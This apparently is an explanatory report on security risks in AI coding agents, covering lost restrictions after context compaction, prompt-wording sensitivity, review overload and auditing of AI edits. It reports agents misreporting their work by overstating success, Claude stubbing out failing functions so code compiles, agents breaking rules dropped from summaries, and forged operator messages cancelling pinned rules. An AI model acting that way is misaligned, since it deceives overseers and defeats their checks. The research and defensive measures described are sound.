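Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference probably explains part of the rise in the table, because the two GPT models filled their context faster and so wrote most of the later summaries. At the lowest limit, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run and Claude about five.

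Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about as well when the harness summarized at 160,000 tokens as when it waited until 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test that involved reproducing research papers. A developer who checked only the first two models' task scores would conclude that compaction was harmless. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent can recover its progress from files.

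#### Do agents then break the missing rules?

The evidence from these long tasks is weak. Salle and colleagues checked each rule after each compaction, excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first one. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The first rate is double the second, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. Most of Claude's cheating also began before its first compaction, so a lost rule can't have caused it.

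Chen's much higher figure of 38% is consistent with this, because in Chen's test a forbidden request always followed the summary. An agent rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online, and then it makes no difference if the summary drops a ban on internet access. The risk depends on the task as much as on the summary, since a missing restriction does harm only when the work later leads the agent towards what it forbids.

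#### What real sessions lose

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Before compaction, the users had stated 269 requirements that still applied. The summaries kept 81% of them, a much better result than in CONPACT. One reason is that the 269 included descriptions of what to build, which a summary of unfinished work naturally contains:

| Type of instruction | Missing from the summary |
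|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What not to change or do | 36.8% |

Instructions about method and limits disappeared about six times as often as feature requests, but nearly two-thirds of them were kept, more than double the best rate for CONPACT's GitHub restrictions. Better models or different summary prompts may explain the gap. The results also depend on the judge. A second judge, from another company, found 24.5% of all the requirements missing instead of 19%.

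Of the requirements that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summaries had left out (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). The difference is again in the expected direction, but it is too small to rule out chance.

### "Do not change the login module"

Suppose that a developer gives a coding agent this job:

> Upgrade the project to version 5 of the web framework and get all the tests passing. Do not change the login module. The security team has just reviewed it.

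The agent works through the project for several hours and fills its context window. The summary reads:

> The goal is to upgrade to version 5 and get all tests passing. Of the 215 tests, 212 pass. The other three fail because `login.py` calls `rotate_id()`, which version 5 no longer has. The next step is to fix `login.py`.

Everything in it is true, and it is a useful guide to finishing the upgrade. It also turns the one file that the developer had ruled out into the next step. The agent now makes this edit:

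```diff
  def log_in(request, user):
-     request.session.rotate_id()
      request.session["user_id"] = user.id
```

All 215 tests pass, but the deleted line, `rotate_id()`, gave each visitor a new session ID at login. A session ID is a string that the browser sends with every request so that the website can recognize the visitor. If the ID stays the same at login, an attacker can get someone to use a session ID the attacker already knows, wait for that person to log in, and then use the same ID to enter the account. This attack is called session fixation (CWE-384).

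If the summary had kept the restriction, the agent should have stopped at 212 tests and explained that the upgrade needed a change to the login module. The developer could then have asked the security team for the version 5 equivalent. The agent can see from the failing tests what remains to be done, but no file in the project marks `login.py` as off limits.

Even a harmless edit to the same file would have been a problem, because the security team's review would no longer apply to the code in use. The developer might not notice until much later, since the instruction is still visible at the top of the chat.

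### Keeping restrictions out of the summary's reach

The simplest remedy is a better summary prompt, but it helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every requirement that should govern later replies. On the chat conversations, this raised the share of restrictions that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

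Another option is to keep the first messages word for word and shorten only what follows. In Chen's tests this reduced violations to 0%, but the rule was always at the beginning. This method might not have saved Yue's email, since her agent was already working on other accounts when she gave the restriction.

#### A separate list of restrictions

Wang and colleagues had more success by recording the user's restrictions separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting restriction to a list. After every compaction, the harness places the list below the summary.

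| | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions in the summary alone | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Restrictions in the separate list | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with summary and list | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

The first and third rows are averages over the six summarizing methods that Wang and colleagues tested on the shorter conversations. The extra model took at most about 13 seconds for a 100,000-token conversation.

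It caught 97.1% of restrictions on preferences, such as using metric units, but only 88.2% of restrictions on actions, such as sending an email or running a command, where mistakes do the most harm. In chat conversations, it caught 82.7% of restrictions on actions, missing about one in six.

The test also made the task easier than it would be in real use. By default, each restriction began with "For the rest of this session", which marks it as lasting. The extractor is instructed to ignore anything that applies only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases, so it could well skip "Do not change the login module" or "don't action until I tell you to". It also looks for new restrictions only in the user's messages, so it would miss a company rule that the agent had found in a document. And because it only adds to the list, a restriction that the user later lifts could stay in force.

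#### Re-inserting the rule after each summary

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the exact text of a rule outside the conversation and inserts it again after every compaction. It adds about 47 tokens each time and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, including in the episodes with the two basic attacks. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. They also followed the relevant rule when Chen pinned 15 irrelevant ones alongside it.

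Chen's result of 0% looks better than the 13 failures in 100 that remained when Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction, but the difference may come from the tests. Chen's agents made a single decision soon after the rule reappeared, while the inbox agent received only one reminder and worked through hundreds of emails. Re-inserting a rule after each compaction may not be often enough if the agent does a lot of work between compactions.

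Pinning can't protect an understanding that the user never put into words. A harness that pins automatically must also find the rule first, so it can make the same mistakes as the extractor.

Pinning the rules also failed against forged cancellations. When Chen added a recent message that claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules, agents broke the rule in 17% of attempts. Labelling the pinned text as impossible for any message to override lowered this to 10%. The model receives the real rule and the forged cancellation as text in the same prompt, and has no dependable way to check who wrote either. Chen therefore argues that real rule changes should reach the harness through a separate channel that nothing in the conversation can imitate.

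## Why is it hard to predict which change will be unsafe?

Changing a single character in a prompt can lead a model to write insecure code instead of secure code. Most such changes have no effect, and researchers have found only weak signs of which ones will matter. Chance, product updates and instructions that users can't see also alter the result. However, a model tends to repeat certain kinds of flaw, so these are easier to predict than the effect of a particular change.

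### Repeatable does not mean stable

A model is repeatable if the same prompt always gives the same output, and stable if similar prompts give similar outputs. A model can be repeatable without being stable, in which case running a prompt a hundred times does not show what the model would output if a comma were removed.

The difference comes from the way a model picks its words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

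*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. As *T* approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets almost all the probability. At "temperature 0", the software always picks that token.

Suppose a model is writing Python code to generate password-reset links. It can use the `secrets` module, whose values an attacker can't guess, or the `random` module, whose values are predictable. If the model gives `secrets` a probability of 51% and `random` 49%, it always uses `secrets` at temperature 0. A typo elsewhere in the prompt might shift the probabilities to 49% and 51%, and the model would then always use `random`. With random sampling, the model's choice would vary between runs of the same prompt, but the typo would raise the chance of using `random` only from 49% to 51%.

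The rest of the program then follows from that choice, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it.

### One changed character

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested three open coding models: CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B. The tasks covered C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and each had one test for whether the code worked and one for whether it was secure.

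To check repeatability, the researchers ran every original prompt three times at temperature 0. The test results differed between runs in only 2 of 324 cases (108 tasks for each of the three models). They attributed both to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. They compared test results, not the code itself, so the code may have varied more often.

The stability test changed each prompt one token at a time. It replaced one character in the token with a random letter, replaced three characters, or swapped the whole token for a similar one. With six versions of each, there were 18 changes per token, or roughly 2,000 altered prompts for a typical task.

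Knowing which word someone altered is often not enough to predict the result, because at most positions only a few of the 18 changes made any difference. Still, in many tasks some changes altered the outcome, and they did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Changes in the middle of a prompt were the most harmful on average.

In one Python task, the prompt asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder and returns True if this succeeds, or False "otherwise, if any error occurs". With that wording, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code that checked where each file would go. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the check vanished. In simplified form, the two answers differ like this:

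```diff
  with tarfile.open(archive_path) as archive:
-     for item in archive.getmembers():
-         target = os.path.join(folder, item.name)
-         if not is_within(folder, target):
-             raise Exception("Unsafe path")
      archive.extractall(folder)
```

An archive can contain a file named `../../etc/passwd`, and the second version would write it outside the chosen folder. The earlier manuals example also involved path traversal, but there the rewritten prompt had lost a requirement. Here the request never mentioned the check, and its meaning did not change. Even the first version is not fully secure, because it compares the paths character by character, so a target in `/srv/files2` counts as inside `/srv/files`. The benchmark's security test did not catch that flaw.

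In another case, changing "path" to "LotY" in a prompt for a C++ function that lists a folder led Qwen3-Coder to paste the user's text into a system command, which allows code injection. The researchers suggest that the change removed a sign that the text was untrusted, but the altered prompt still called the folder "user-provided". Other changes made the code safer. In a task about building a web address from a user ID, garbling the words "user ID" often led the same model to add a check it had left out before.

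Random sampling does not remove the problem. Sternfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, generated ten answers to every prompt, and counted a change only if the shift was too large to be explained by chance. Every combination of model and language still had tasks where a small change significantly altered the results. Ten answers per prompt can reveal only large shifts, so the experiment would have missed small ones like the difference between 49% and 51% in the invented example.

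### Can the model's internal state give a warning?

Before a model writes anything, it converts the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sternfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these numbers whether the code would both work and be secure.

The probes were measured by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a probe rates a random prompt that led to bad code as riskier than a random prompt that led to good code. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

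| Type of flaw | Mean AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks, such as SQL injection | 0.753 | 0.640 to 0.857 |
| Insecure defaults, such as weak encryption | 0.674 | 0.584 to 0.761 |

The probes therefore put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order for missing input checks, and about a third for insecure defaults. The researchers think this difference arises because an input check adds several lines, so the model has to choose it early, while an insecure default can depend on a single token chosen much later. They have not tested this explanation directly, and they sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand.

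An alarm also needs a threshold, and with these scores any threshold is a poor compromise. Suppose that one prompt in ten leads to bad code and that the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for good code and one for bad. (This is an assumption for illustration, not a result of the study.) To catch 80% of the bad cases, the alarm must be quite sensitive. Out of 1,000 prompts:

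| | AUC 0.753 | AUC 0.674 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases caught, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 900 good cases | about 405 | about 523 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 13% |

Five out of six alarms would be false, and the alarm would still miss a fifth of the bad cases.

Predicting unsafe changes would be harder in real use than in the experiment. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and type of flaw, and only where at least 10% of the changes altered the outcome. Anyone using such a probe would have to know in advance which flaw to look for. They would also need access to the model's hidden states, which commercial providers generally don't give to customers.

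### Removing one phrase at a time

People also shorten prompts, as does some of the rewriting software described earlier. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt loses a single grammatical unit, such as a verb phrase or a subordinate clause. They used a parser to split 150 programming requests, based on common security weaknesses, into grammatical units, then removed one unit at a time to produce 4,320 shortened prompts. Three open models (Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Athene-V2) wrote code in C, Java and Python for every prompt, and the researchers checked the code for vulnerabilities with CodeQL, a static-analysis tool.

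The overall rates of flagged code changed fairly little:

| | Python, original | Python, shortened | Java, original | Java, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 40.7% | 45.5% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Phi-4 | 38.0% | 45.2% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Athene-V2 | 37.3% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 9.6% |

In C, CodeQL flagged only one or two of the original programs per model, too few to compare. The paper's text says the Python rates were lower after the removals, but they were higher according to its counts. Long prompts also produced more shortened versions than short ones, so they had more influence on the second figure in each pair. The paper concludes that most removals made no difference to security.

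Some kinds of removal stood out for how often flagged code followed them. The study measured this with risk ratios, which divide the rate of flagged code after one kind of removal by the rate after all the others. A ratio of 1.5 means that flagged code was one and a half times as common after that kind of removal as after the others.

| What they removed | Language | Risk ratio | Models with a significant result |
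|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with words like "how" or "when" | Python | 1.73 to 1.88 | 3 of 3 |
| Verb phrases | Python | 1.12 to 1.15 | 2 of 3 |
| Part of the second sentence | Python | 1.25 to 1.30 | 3 of 3 |
| Part of the sixth, seventh or eighth sentence | Python | 1.99 to 2.24 | 3 of 3 |
| Part of the opening sentence | Java | 1.61 to 2.31 | 3 of 3 |

Cicalese and colleagues advise developers to state explicitly which data a program should handle, how, and under what conditions. This is sensible advice, but the ratios compare different groups of prompts, not the same prompt before and after a deletion, so they don't show that deleting a "how" phrase makes code 88% more likely to be vulnerable. Only a long prompt has an eighth sentence to shorten, and long prompts may be for riskier programs. In some of these groups CodeQL flagged every program, which suggests that the original prompts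 also led to vulnerable code.

The Java results show how hard prediction is. When text was removed from the opening sentence, CodeQL flagged 10.4% of Qwen's programs, compared with 10.1% for the original prompts. Phi-4's rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6%, even though it has the highest risk ratio in the table. Only Athene-V2 showed a clear rise, from 5.5% to 9.7%. The Python results for "how" and "when" are more striking, with 70% to 85% of programs flagged, but these percentages are consistent with a group of only 27 shortened prompts. Comparing each shortened prompt with its own original would be a better test.

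### Do newer models behave the same way?

Both of these wording studies used open models that are older and weaker than today's leading systems, and neither appears to have a published replication on a leading model. Sternfeld and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, and got broadly similar results. That model was more sensitive to the changes than one with only 3 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make a model stable.

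The paper explains that commercial services don't reveal hidden states and that generating so many answers with the largest models would cost too much. Only the probes need hidden states, though. Testing the character changes requires only prompts and outputs, so a company could run that part on its own models.

Einstein and colleagues searched for prompts that lead models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write flawed code. Their guided search found new prompts of this kind up to twice as successfully as rephrasing the originals. This is some indirect evidence that wording matters, because the guided search should have had no such advantage if wording made no difference. But the rephrasings could also change the programming scenario, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small edits.

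Larger, deliberate changes to a prompt have more predictable effects. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to build web applications from 100 specifications. Each tool built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. Across the 400 applications, the extra paragraph reduced scanner findings by about a third (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%), and the effect was about the same for both tools.

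But the paragraph also roughly doubled the number of packages that the applications declared, which its author might not have expected. This was partly because the agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half, but serious warnings about their packages increased. Even a developer who knew that the paragraph would help on average would have had to check each application for other changes.

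### Flaws that return under new wording

If every flaw depended on the exact wording, nobody could predict any of them. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how many flaws reappear when someone asks for the same web application in different words. They wrote four paraphrases of each request, had six models build an application from every version, and searched the results with two static-analysis tools. Their measure is:

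persistence = flaws found in at least two of the five versions / flaws found in any version

A "flaw" here is a type of weakness in a particular feature, such as a login page that does not limit how often a visitor can guess a password. If the five versions contain 20 different flaws in total, and five of those appear in more than one version, persistence is 25%.

For each model, the researchers also built a table of the flaws the model tended to produce with each visible feature. They used the table to predict flaws in applications not used to build it, and counted a success if at least one prediction matched a finding from the scanner.

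| Model | Persistence under rewording | New applications with a correct prediction (CodeQL) |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | 35.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.1% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 21.4% | 85% |
| Grok | 12.0% | 77% |

Between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the flaws appeared in only one of the five versions. Each model built only one application per version, so this does not prove that the wording caused the flaws. Five applications built from an identical prompt might have differed just as much.

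Across all the models, predictions from the tables succeeded for 69.4% of the new applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. This is compatible with low persistence, because a prediction needs only one match to succeed and some flaws are common throughout a model's work. The advantage over guessing remained when the researchers excluded the five most common types of finding. In a sample they checked by hand, they judged that 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of the other scanner's were real insecure patterns.

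When a model's mistakes follow a pattern, both defenders and attackers can use it. A company that knows its model often writes login pages that don't limit password guesses can test every login page for that flaw. An attacker who can tell which model built a website knows what to try first, without seeing its code.

### The same prompt can give a different result next month

So far only the prompt has changed, but in everyday use the result may differ even when the prompt is identical.

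#### Random sampling

Many products use a temperature above 0, so the same prompt can lead to a flaw in some runs and not in others. If a prompt leads to a flaw in 20% of runs, a single test has an 80% chance of looking clean, and five tests have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of all looking clean. Einstein and colleagues therefore ran each prompt repeatedly until they could reasonably estimate how often it led to a flaw. A developer who asks for an edit once and reviews the answer sees only one of the possible results.

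#### Hidden instructions

A provider can change the system prompt without telling users, and the same instruction can affect models differently. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested 50 programming requests with and without a system prompt that asked for secure code. The share of vulnerable answers fell from 66% to 58% for GPT-4o but rose from 68% to 70% for Llama 3.3. Llama's increase amounts to one answer out of 50, so the difference between these old models could be chance.

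#### Product updates

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is a provider's own account of how updates made a coding tool worse. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had deteriorated. The company traced the complaints to three changes:

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce waiting | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
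| 26 March | Faulty update that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's break | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | New line in the system prompt that limited the length of messages | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation | 20 April |

None of these updates changed the underlying models, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The third update was the closest to a small wording change. Anthropic tested the new line for several weeks and saw no decline. It found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

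The three changes affected different users at different times, so at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The faulty update had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. The account concerns code quality, not security, so it is unknown whether the tool introduced more vulnerabilities during those weeks.

Replacing the model can change which flaws to expect. When Kordonsky and colleagues used one model's table to predict another model's flaws, the share of findings it covered fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points. They compared different models, mostly from different companies, so the drop between versions of the same model may be smaller.

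Updates are frequent enough to complicate research. Claude Code went through ten releases while Andročec was generating his applications. He generated the two versions of each application consecutively, so both came from the same release in 196 of the 200 pairs. A developer who compares today's edit with one from last month usually lacks this control, and may blame a new prompt for a difference that an update caused.

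## Why is it hard to audit what the model changed?

To audit an AI edit, a reviewer has to find out what changed and whether the program still blocks everything it should. AI tools now produce more changes than people have time to read closely, so reviewers rely on the diff, the agent's own report and automated scans. An unsafe change can look fine in all three. If a vulnerability turns up later, there may be no way to tell whether a model or a person wrote the faulty line.

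### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026, when output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The total number of pull requests had by then grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and the reviews changed:

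| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention. Pull requests with an "AI" label received about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same developers. But nearly a third of all changes received no human review.

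The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. This is fairly good evidence that the extra code did not often break the product, since engineers would have reverted more of it. It is weak evidence about security, because people revert a change when they notice a problem, and a missing ownership check causes no crash and few complaints. A team that does find a vulnerability may well patch it rather than revert the change. The study also ended about five months after AI's share of the code began its steepest rise, and vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years. He et al. find no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that revert rates miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

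This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

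A company can decide in advance which changes a person must read, as He and colleagues recommend, but it then has to accept that some of the others will go unread.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, is an extreme case. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. In May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the finished change added just over a million. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude, which wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak.

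A person who could review 500 lines an hour without a break would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read the new code once. He and colleagues measured a far lower pace of three commented reviews a month, which comes to fewer than 200 lines at the company's final median of 61 lines per pull request. At that pace, reviewing one minute of Claude's peak output would take about seven months. Those reviewers spent most of their time on other work, so this pace shows how much commented review a company gets in practice, not how fast anyone can read.

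Sumner did not try to read everything. He relied on several other checks:

- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They received only the diff, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
- Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on the programming language, had to pass on all six platforms. On one version of Linux, that meant 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks.
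- Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, compared many of the old and new files himself, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.
- After merging the code, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find faults.

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions (things the port had broken). Fuzzing had led to around 15 further pull requests. Sumner does not say how many problems the security reviews found or how serious they were. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison confirmed this from the names of Rust files inside the installed program.

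Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only what people had noticed within two months, and the account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. The port was also unusually easy to check. Every new file had an old one to compare it with, which isn't the case when an agent adds a feature, and the tests were far more thorough than those of most projects.

### What a diff leaves out

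A reviewer can read every line of a diff and still miss what the changes do. When code moves from one file to another, the diff usually shows a deleted block and an added block. Reviewers at sketch.dev missed a "break" that became a "continue" during such a move. Git has an option (`--color-moved`) that colours unchanged moved lines differently, so an altered line stands out.

Colouring would not have helped with some of the regressions in Bun, most of which came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Here is a simplified example:

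```text
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always runs, but Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in test builds, and the compiler removes the whole line from the version users receive. As a result, part of Bun's development server failed for some users but worked in test builds. A permission check inside `debug_assert!` would also be missing from the released program.

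A code diff also doesn't show changes to the prompt. A reviewer could not tell from it that the rewriting model in the product manuals example had dropped a requirement, or that a summary had left out "Do not change the login module". Teams can store the original request, the rewritten prompt and any summaries with the patch, and diff those too. This isn't always possible, because some products hide the rewritten text, and part of what Codex keeps after compaction is encrypted.

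The hardest thing to see is a line that should be there but isn't. Suppose that an agent adds a way to refund an invoice:

```diff
+ @app.post("/invoices/<invoice_id>/refund")
+ def refund_invoice(invoice_id):
+     invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
+     payments.refund(invoice)
+     return "Refunded"
```

These five lines contain no errors and do what the developer asked for, but if no other part of the program checks who sent the request, anyone can order a refund. To notice this, the reviewer has to know that only staff may issue refunds and that this project enforces such rules inside each function. Neither fact appears in the diff. A written list of rules for each kind of change, such as "every function that moves money must check the user's role", gives the reviewer something to compare the code with.

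### Do people trust the code too much?

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes the best-known study of this question, a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues that is now largely out of date. They gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Those with access to an early OpenAI coding model wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Within the AI group, people who trusted the model less and worked harder on their prompts wrote more secure code.

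A newer experiment did not find the same harm. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to get permission to read a user's Gmail account. With Copilot, more of the code worked, but it was not significantly more secure. Copilot ran on GPT-4o at the time, so the result may not apply to current agents. Comparisons like this are also difficult because some security mistakes, such as opening an insecure connection, appear only once the code works.

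Many participants were still overconfident and did not recognize that their finished code was insecure. All of them knew the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts. People can also misjudge code they wrote themselves, so this does not show that Copilot caused the overconfidence.

Developers' general attitude to AI is a poor guide to how carefully they check its work. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of 14 developers, most did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and they mostly rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet during the coding sessions, none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed unstated security problems without a hint.

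### Does the agent's report match its work?

Someone who can't read the whole patch may read the agent's report on it instead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done. The reports came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of the reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

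In one case, a user's program kept failing because some database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and incorrectly reported that the tables would now be there in time. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 disputed claims from cases where a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the mistake. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. For example, the agent said a feature worked when nothing in the records established that it did. This kind of error is risky for security because it discourages the user from checking further.

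Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in a much larger study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 406 of them (1.7%). The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, including claims about tests and results. Gong and colleagues used a formula that compares the length of the description with the size of the change. It also compares the files and type of task mentioned in the description with the actual ones, but it does not examine what the code does. On 600 pull requests that people had also labelled, the formula missed 45% of the mismatches, and 26% of its alarms were false.

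Among 432 partial or complete mismatches that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common types were:

| Problem with the description | Share |
|---|---|
| It claims changes that the agent did not make | 45.4% |
| It leaves out significant changes | 22.0% |
| It is generic or unfinished text | 18.8% |

Omissions probably matter most for security. If a patch described as "support larger uploads" also deletes the file-type check, the description is true, but a reviewer who relies on it has no reason to look for the deletion. Neither study measured how often descriptions leave out a change that affects security.

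Reviewers accepted most of the mismatched pull requests from the four agents other than GitHub Copilot. The paper's figures give an acceptance rate of about 62% for these, compared with about 83% for the same agents' other pull requests. With Copilot included, the rates were 28.3% and 80.0%. The 28.3% is weak evidence that reviewers usually notice mismatches, because Copilot produced more than half of the mismatched pull requests and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Some of Copilot's may have been unfinished drafts, since the paper advises reviewers to look out for empty diffs and "work in progress" labels.

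The best way to audit the changes is to check the agent's report against the session record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The detector tests only the claims in a report, so it may miss omissions. Asking the agent directly about bugs may help with those, since agents often recognized their own flaws when researchers asked.

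### What scanners miss, and what they flag by mistake

Static analysis can keep up with the volume of AI-written code, but it produces false alarms and misses real flaws. In the earlier sorting example, a simple rule might flag any database query that the program builds by joining pieces of text. The rule would catch the vulnerable version of the order page, but it would also raise a false alarm on the repaired version, which adds only column names from a fixed list.

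A more advanced scanner traces where each value comes from, so it may detect that the customer's text never reaches the repaired query. Tracing is harder when a value passes through a library, a configuration file or another program. The scanner's makers must then choose between reporting uncertain cases, which adds false alarms, and ignoring them, which misses more real flaws. False alarms take up reviewers' time, as in Theori's scan, where most of the detections were duplicates or could not be confirmed.

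A general-purpose scanner would miss the problem in the refund function because the function contains no dangerous call or suspicious text, and the scanner has no information about who may issue refunds in this shop.

Counting warnings before and after an edit has the same weakness. *SWE-chat* ran the scanner Semgrep before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) and counted new warnings in the files the commit modified. Commits that agents wrote with little human involvement added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by people alone and 0.15 for joint work. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the warnings are unconfirmed. The method also leaves out files the commit did not modify, even if the commit removed a protection they relied on.

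Code can also pass a scan by not doing its job. During the Bun port, Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that do no real work. He noticed and changed the instructions. Suppose that an agent did the same to a function that decides whether a software update is genuine:

```python
def signature_is_valid(update):
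    return True
```

A scanner would find almost nothing to flag in this stub. If the original function used an outdated hash method, replacing it would even remove a warning. But the program now installs any update, including a forged one. A stub that returned `False` would be safe but useless, because the program would reject every update. A test therefore has to try both a genuine update and a forged one, and count the code as secure only if the program accepts the first and rejects the second. Task scores also need careful interpretation, since in long sessions they stayed high while summaries lost the user's rules.

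### Tracing a vulnerability back to an AI tool

Even after somebody finds a vulnerability, it can be hard to establish that an AI tool introduced it. The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, tries to do this for published vulnerabilities in open-source software:

1. It finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. It uses Git's history to find earlier commits that wrote the faulty lines.
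3. It searches those commits for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a tool's email address or a line naming it as co-author.
4. A language model then judges whether the AI-written commit really introduced the flaw.

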